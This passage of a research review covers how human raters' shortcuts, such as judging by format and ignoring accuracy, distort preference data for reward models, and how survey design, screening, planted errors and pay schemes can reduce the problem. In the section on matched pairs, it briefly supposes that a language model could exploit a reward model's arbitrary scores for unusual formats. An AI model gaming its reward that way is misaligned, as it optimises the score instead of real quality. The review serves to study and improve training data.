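In the earlier test with 200 imitated people, the estimator used 200,000 labels and produced an angle of 41° instead of 63°, with 8% of pairs misranked instead of 12%. The simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its symmetry assumption. It also did better than a method that used rater identities to sort people into two, three or five types. Sorting into two types improved on the ordinary model, but three or five types did worse than two, perhaps because each type had too few labels.

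Shortcuts could violate symmetry much more severely, because they tend to favour features that are easy to notice. If 20% of raters ignore accuracy and the rest give it a weight of 1, the average weight is 0.8. Symmetry would require another 20% to give accuracy a weight of 1.6, and there is no reason to expect such raters.

The table shows how this affects the earlier example. Each figure is the ratio of the weight on format to the weight on accuracy, assuming unlimited data and independent, normally distributed attributes. If everyone judged carefully, the ratio would be 1.

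| Method | 20% ignore accuracy | 10% follow format without error | 20% follow format without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.55 |
| Separate scale for each rater | 1.14 | 1.44 | No weight on accuracy |
| Sign estimator | 1.23 | 1.29 | 1.89 |

When some raters ignore accuracy, the sign estimator gives a value close to 1.25, the ratio of the average weights, even though symmetry does not hold. But it recovers the preferences raters show in their choices, not what they would choose after checking the facts.

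Raters who follow format without error distort the sign estimator more than the ordinary model. The estimator's weights depend on where the majority changes sides, which happens among close pairs, where format raters have the most influence. If more than about 34% of raters follow format this way, the sign estimator gives accuracy no weight.

### Leaving the noise distribution open

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption that everyone shares one set of scores but drops the logistic curve. The chance of choosing an answer can be any increasing function of how far its score exceeds the other answer's, and the method learns that function from the data.

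That covers raters who have the same values but differ in consistency, as long as the developer assigns them to pairs at random. Even if half of them guess, the share who choose an answer still depends only on its lead, though it follows a flatter curve than the logistic. The method therefore works without rater identifiers in this case and, unlike MixDPO, without assuming how scale is distributed.

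Kallus proposes three ways to train a language model without knowing the curve. The first alternates between fitting an increasing curve to the choices and adjusting the language model. The second estimates the curve by averaging the choices across pairs with similar predicted leads. The third compares pairs with other pairs instead of estimating the curve, on the principle that an answer with a larger lead should win more often.

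In the tests, Kallus distorted the curve by giving one answer a head start in half of the comparisons and the other answer the same head start in the rest. Without head starts, an answer with a one-point lead won 98% of the time. With head starts of 1.5 points, a one-point lead won only 56% of the time, while a two-point lead still won 94%. Direct preference optimization got worse as the distortion grew. In small simulations with 1,000 labelled pairs, the method that averages over similar leads performed best throughout.

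The same pattern appeared when Kallus trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 pairs labelled by a simulated rater. The pair-against-pair method was the most stable of the three. Because there were only four repetitions, Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. Both tests changed only the shape of the noise, so they provide no evidence about raters with different values.

A flexible curve can't correct for raters who ignore an attribute. If 20% of raters ignore accuracy, an answer that leads by one unit of format wins 73% of the time, while one that leads by one unit of accuracy wins 68%. Whatever the shape of the curve, the method will give format more weight than accuracy.

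It also fails when some pairs are harder to judge than others, because it assumes the same curve for every pair. In Xing's three-answer example, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. If A scores higher than B, then A leads C by more than B does, so any increasing curve would predict that A beats C at least 88% of the time.

The sign estimator avoids this error because it requires only that the better answer win more than half the time. Kallus notes that under this weaker requirement, scores that agree on every winner can still differ greatly in the distances between answers. Economists can recover the relative weights from winners alone when the score is a weighted sum of a few attributes, but Kallus doubts that this is possible for much more flexible models.

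## Can shortcuts be prevented or screened out when labels are collected?

Statistical corrections can only use what raters noticed, so they can't detect a wrong date that nobody checked. A developer can instead design the task so that fewer raters take shortcuts, or identify the raters who do and discard their labels. Health economists have tried both. Making options easier to compare leads people to use more attributes, but reminders and feedback have had small or unwanted effects. Screening is riskier because a common test is whether raters repeat their own choices, and the easiest way to pass is to follow a single attribute.

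### Making options easier to compare

A choice is simpler when the options differ in fewer ways, so some survey designers give both options the same level on a few attributes, a practice they call overlap. If two treatments cause equal pain, for example, a respondent who always decides by pain has to consider another attribute or guess.

Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, tested overlap on 1,432 Australians, who each made 21 choices between two EQ-5D-5L health states. The researchers built the questions by four methods, each once without overlap and once with two of the five attributes equal, and randomly assigned people to the eight versions. They then estimated non-attendance with a latent class model. The table sums the published class shares, first without overlap and then with it.

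| Method of building the questions | Considered all five attributes | Considered only one | Considered none | Average number considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 28.4% → 30.8% | 45.3% → 0% | 15.0% → 21.5% | 2.2 → 3.2 |
| Ngene software | 24.6% → 54.2% | 27.5% → 0% | 8.5% → 22.9% | 2.6 → 3.4 |
| SAS software | 22.3% → 49.4% | 33.1% → 0% | 12.3% → 17.6% | 2.3 → 3.5 |
| Bayesian efficient design | 22.6% → 28.2% | 22.2% → 8.4% | 17.8% → 14.1% | 2.7 → 3.0 |

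Overlap raised the average number of attributes respondents used in every version, and respondents who used only one almost disappeared, though some of them may not have become more attentive. When a lexicographic respondent's top attribute ties, she moves to the next one, and she then appears in the model as using two. Her choices reveal more of her preferences even though her rule hasn't changed. Others may have guessed when their favourite attribute tied, which could explain why the share who considered no attributes rose in three of the four comparisons.

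The shares are rough because the researchers dropped most classes that held less than 5% of people, and their model can misclassify weak preferences as inattention. Response times give the classes some support. People classed as considering everything took a median of 6.3 minutes over the 21 choices, compared with 3.2 minutes for those classed as considering nothing. But 56% of the people classed as considering nothing said they had considered the whole description, so either the model or their memory was often wrong.

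Jiang and colleagues also summarise a 2018 experiment by Jonker and others, in which overlap raised the average number of attributes considered from two to three out of five. Jonker's group combined overlap with colour coding, which shades the levels so that differences stand out. In 2019 they reported that these changes can also make choices more consistent and reduce survey dropout.

### Reminders and interviewers

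Adding a reminder takes less work than redesigning the task. Kassie, Zeleke and colleagues (2022) tested one in *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics*. They interviewed 960 farm households in Ethiopia about facilities at livestock markets, such as a veterinary clinic, and the fee for using the market. Each household made 12 choices. After the sixth, the interviewer mentioned that some earlier respondents had not paid attention to every service, and asked the household to consider them all.

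Kassie and colleagues report that the share who considered everything rose from 0.6% to 18%, but these figures come from different models. In a model where people could ignore one attribute or all of them, the share was 0.6% before the reminder and 0.5% after it. In a model that also allowed for people who ignored two attributes, it rose from 6% to 18%. Both models agree that fewer people ignored the fee, with a fall from 77% to 49% in the simpler one and from 83% to 71% in the other. (Some class labels in the paper, such as "fenced shed only", name the attribute that people ignored.)

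In the second model, the share who considered the fee rose from about 17% to 28%. This should have cut willingness to pay by about 40%, by the earlier approximation for pooled trade-off rates. It fell by only 15% for a veterinary clinic, and the researchers detected a change for only two of the eight facilities. Many people who seemed to ignore the fee had probably given it a little weight all along. The experiment also had no control group, so practice, rather than the reminder, could have produced the changes.

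An interviewer might keep people attentive throughout a survey. In *Mode and Frame Matter*, Watson, Porteous and colleagues (2019) gave the same survey about British pharmacies to at least 1,000 people in each of four groups, then asked them which attributes they had ignored.

| Survey | Said they considered everything | Said they ignored cost | Average time | Price per respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
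| Interviews at home | 64.4% | 8.4% | 22 minutes | £37.50 |
| Mail | 51.3% | 9.9% | 21 minutes | £18.20 |
| First internet panel | 74.5% | 2.6% | 16 minutes | £8.20 |
| Second internet panel | 73.5% | 3.1% | 16 minutes | £2.50 |

Members of internet panels finished sooner and said they had considered more, although Watson and colleagues had expected the interviews to give the best results. The panel members may be practised at surveys, more careful with money, or less willing to admit to a shortcut. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because Watson and colleagues recruited each group in the usual way for its type of survey.

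Willingness to pay was also higher by mail, on average 1.8 times as high as in the first panel. Respondents who ignore the cost explain little of this difference. If 10% of one group and 3% of another ignore it, the approximation predicts a difference of about 8%.

### When feedback changes preferences

Correcting a specific mistake, which seems more direct than a general reminder, did not stop most respondents from repeating it in *Guidance or Misdirection?* (Genie, Reed and Ozdemir, 2026), a study of 626 Americans with heart failure. A training question offered them two implantable devices, which had no benefit and carried a risk of death or complications, or no device. More than half, 340 people, chose a device. A random half of these were then told that the device would not improve their daily activities but could kill or harm them, and were allowed to answer again. Of those told, 71%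 chose a device again.

The message still affected the real choices that followed. The predicted chance of declining a device was 18% among people who had seen the message and 10% among the rest. People who had seen it also chose less consistently, with a scale about 25% smaller, although the researchers had expected feedback to have the opposite effect. In a latent class model, the message made little difference to the largest class, made a risk-averse class much less consistent, and made a class that often declined devices more consistent.

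The message was shown to respondents at random, so it probably caused these differences. It is less clear whether the message made their choices noisier, because a smaller scale can also mean that their tastes had diverged. Genie and colleagues suggest that some respondents began to second-guess themselves. They also cite a study in which extra time to think made choices more consistent but changed how much weight people gave to the attributes.

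Developers who correct their raters face the same difficulty. A rater who is told that she overlooked a false statement may learn to check facts, but she may also learn that the developer dislikes a certain kind of answer. Her later labels will then repeat the developer's opinion.

### The case against deleting odd responses

Some health economists delete respondents who choose an option that is worse on every attribute, or who always follow the same attribute. Lancsar and Louviere argued against this in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments* (2006). They wrote that choices that look irrational may reflect valid preferences, so deleting them can bias the sample as well as shrink it. Random utility models already allow for occasional odd choices.

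Under the logit model, a good respondent who values the better option 2 points more than the worse one will still pick the worse one 12% of the time. A single test question would therefore remove about one in eight such respondents, while half of those who guess would pass.

Deleting people who always follow one attribute can do more harm. In the earlier example with cures, only 14% of the people who chose the cure in all eight tasks were lexicographic. The rest were willing to trade but valued the cure highly. When people value cures to different degrees, this filter removes those who value them most, so the remaining data will understate how much people value a cure.

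In the heart failure survey, the training question would have disqualified 54% of respondents. Most of those who saw the message stood by their choice, so inattention is unlikely to explain all of these cases. They may have assumed that a device has benefits the survey didn't mention, or preferred any treatment to none.

The argument is weaker for people who guessed throughout, because excluding them loses no information about preferences. Jiang and colleagues recommend excluding respondents who ignored every attribute. For those who ignored only some, they recommend checking whether the results change without them. A developer also has a reason to discard labels that doesn't apply to a health economist. If the aim is to estimate the deliberative reward, a label from someone who never read the answer is poor evidence, even if she sincerely likes bullet points.

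### Filtering by consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters from the harm ratings in PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they describe repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and counting each score above 50 out of 100 as a vote for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from all of them, changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

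The result shows that the labels depend on which raters are used, but not that the filtered labels are better. The more consistent half gave higher ratings on average, so prompts near the cut-off of 50 will change label whichever half is right. To show an improvement, the researchers would have needed an independent standard, such as the judgments of people who had studied each prompt at length. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

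A filter based on their measure of consistency could favour raters who look only at the topic. For each rater, the measure divides the variance of her ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance in random groups of her ratings. It doesn't use repeated prompts. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a score of 80 would seem perfectly consistent. Another rater might read the prompts more closely, giving 10 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for instructions, and seem inconsistent as a result.

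### Matched pairs of AI answers

The equivalent of overlap in preference labelling is a pair of answers with the same length or format. Take the earlier example, in which 20% of raters always pick the better-formatted answer. If one answer is a unit more accurate and the other a unit better formatted, the more accurate answer wins 40% of comparisons. If the two are equally well formatted, it wins 68% when the format raters guess and 78% when they pick the more accurate answer instead.

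Raters who guess on pairs matched for format shrink the weights on the features that still vary, such as accuracy and tone, by about the same proportion, so the trade-off rate between those features stays roughly correct. But matched pairs contain no information about how much format should count. A reward model trained only on them could give any score to an unusual format, and a language model might learn to exploit that. Developers therefore need ordinary pairs too. They also need a way to make matched pairs, and a program that rewrites two answers in the same format may change their content.

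Including both same-format and different-format pairs also helps identify raters who decide by format, because they choose predictably when the formats differ and erratically when they don't.

### Guidance and tools for raters

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested whether guidance improves labels. The same people labelled three sets of answer pairs, each under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. They then compared each model's average score across a group of benchmarks with the starting model's 71.0.

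| What the raters had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task, the qualities to look for and guidelines for that pair | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

A language model wrote the descriptions and guidelines. Under the full protocol, raters had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgment themselves.

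Reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.7-point advantage of guidance over bare labelling could be mostly a difference between the sets. The further 2.1 points from the full protocol are harder to explain this way. This comparison can't show whether raters had previously ignored accuracy or had been unable to judge it, since even a careful rater who cares about accuracy may need a search engine to find out that a date is wrong.

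Developers can also ask for a separate rating of each attribute, which makes it hard for raters to skip one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this for answers that have both strengths and weaknesses, though they did not test it. The ratings alone do not show how much accuracy a rater would give up for a better tone, so the developer must choose the weights or also ask for an overall preference. That preference may differ from the one the rater would have given without rating each attribute, since naming an attribute draws attention to it.

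### Repeated pairs and planted errors

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. In their example, repeating 5% of the work in a $5,000 project costs $250.

That is too few for ordinary comparisons. In the running example, where accuracy and format vary independently, many pairs are close, so an attentive rater makes the same choice twice on only 64% of pairs. A rater who guesses does so on 50%. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 100 repeated pairs.

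Showing raters the same pairs more often won't expose shortcuts, either. A rater who ignores accuracy repeats her choice on 59% of pairs, almost as often as the attentive rater. A rater who follows format without error repeats her choice every time. If the developer keeps the raters who most often repeat their own choices, it keeps the one who follows format and drops many who weighed both format and accuracy.

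Pairs with a known error are a better test. Suppose two answers have the same format, but one contains a false statement that would lower its score by 3 points for anyone who noticed it. Attentive raters would pick the correct answer 95% of the time, and raters who judge only by format would pick it half the time. With ten such pairs and a pass mark of eight, about 99% of the attentive raters would pass, as would about 5% of the format-only raters. A lexicographic rater who considers accuracy only when formats tie would also pass. To detect her, the developer has to put the error in the better-formatted answer. Lancsar and Louviere's objection then applies, because a rater might notice the error, decide that it matters less than clarity, and fail the test.

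Developers can also use planted errors to measure how much raters skip towards the end of an answer. They could put the same false statement near the beginning for some raters and near the end for others, and highlight it for a third group. The third group's choices show how much the error matters to people who have seen it. If they pick the correct answer 88% of the time and the group with the late error picks it 65% of the time, about 40% of the late-error group noticed the error, assuming those who missed it chose evenly between the two answers. Highlighting may itself exaggerate the error's importance, as the message in the heart failure survey may have done with risk, so 40% could be too low.

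Developers can easily record response times and use them to find labels given too quickly for the rater to have read the pair. A typical pair in HelpSteer3 has about 3,400 characters, which takes over two minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A rater who answers in 20 seconds has skipped most of it. Less extreme times are harder to interpret because people also answer quickly when a choice is easy, so developers should compare raters' times on the same pairs.

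### Paying raters and screening users

Raters paid a fixed sum per label earn more by hurrying. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a company could pay for quality it can't observe directly. In the paper's model, a rater either judges a pair carefully, which takes effort, or picks at random. The company inspects some of her labels and bases her pay on the result.

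One way to inspect a rater's labels is to compare them with an expert's. This is unreliable for preferences, because a careful rater may have different tastes from the expert. Another way is to show the rater some pairs twice and check whether she gives the same answer both times. The paper works out when this second method requires inspecting fewer labels than the first.

Inspection is imperfect, so the company does worse than it would if it could see quality directly. If pay rises in proportion to measured quality, the company can halve this loss by inspecting twice as many labels. With a single bonus for passing a threshold, it has to inspect almost four times as many. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no other form of contract makes the loss shrink at a faster rate than proportional pay does as the company inspects more labels.

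These results depend on the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater can also save effort by looking only at format, and she will agree with herself more often than someone who reads everything. Pay based on self-agreement would reward that shortcut. Basing part of the pay on whether raters catch planted errors would reduce this incentive, as long as they can't recognise the test pairs.

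A company can't easily repeat questions or plant errors when ordinary users compare answers to their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to draw the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often. If people who pay full attention prefer it with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 picks it with probability

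$$\tfrac12+\eta\,(\mu-\tfrac12).$$

The company estimates $\eta$ from each user's history and keeps the labels of attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the language models they trained.

A user's choices determine only the product of $\eta$ and $\mu-\tfrac12$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive ($\eta=1$, $\mu=0.6$) or barely attentive ($\eta=0.2$, $\mu=1$). Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels. With 50 labels and a true value of 0.6, the standard error is 0.07, so the estimate could easily be 0.53 or 0.67. Even if $\mu$ is known to be 0.6, it takes about 190 labels to distinguish a fully attentive user from one who guesses.

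The assumption that users share tastes is the more doubtful one. If the stronger model also writes longer and better-formatted answers, a user who looks only at length will seem more attentive than one who reads closely but prefers short answers.
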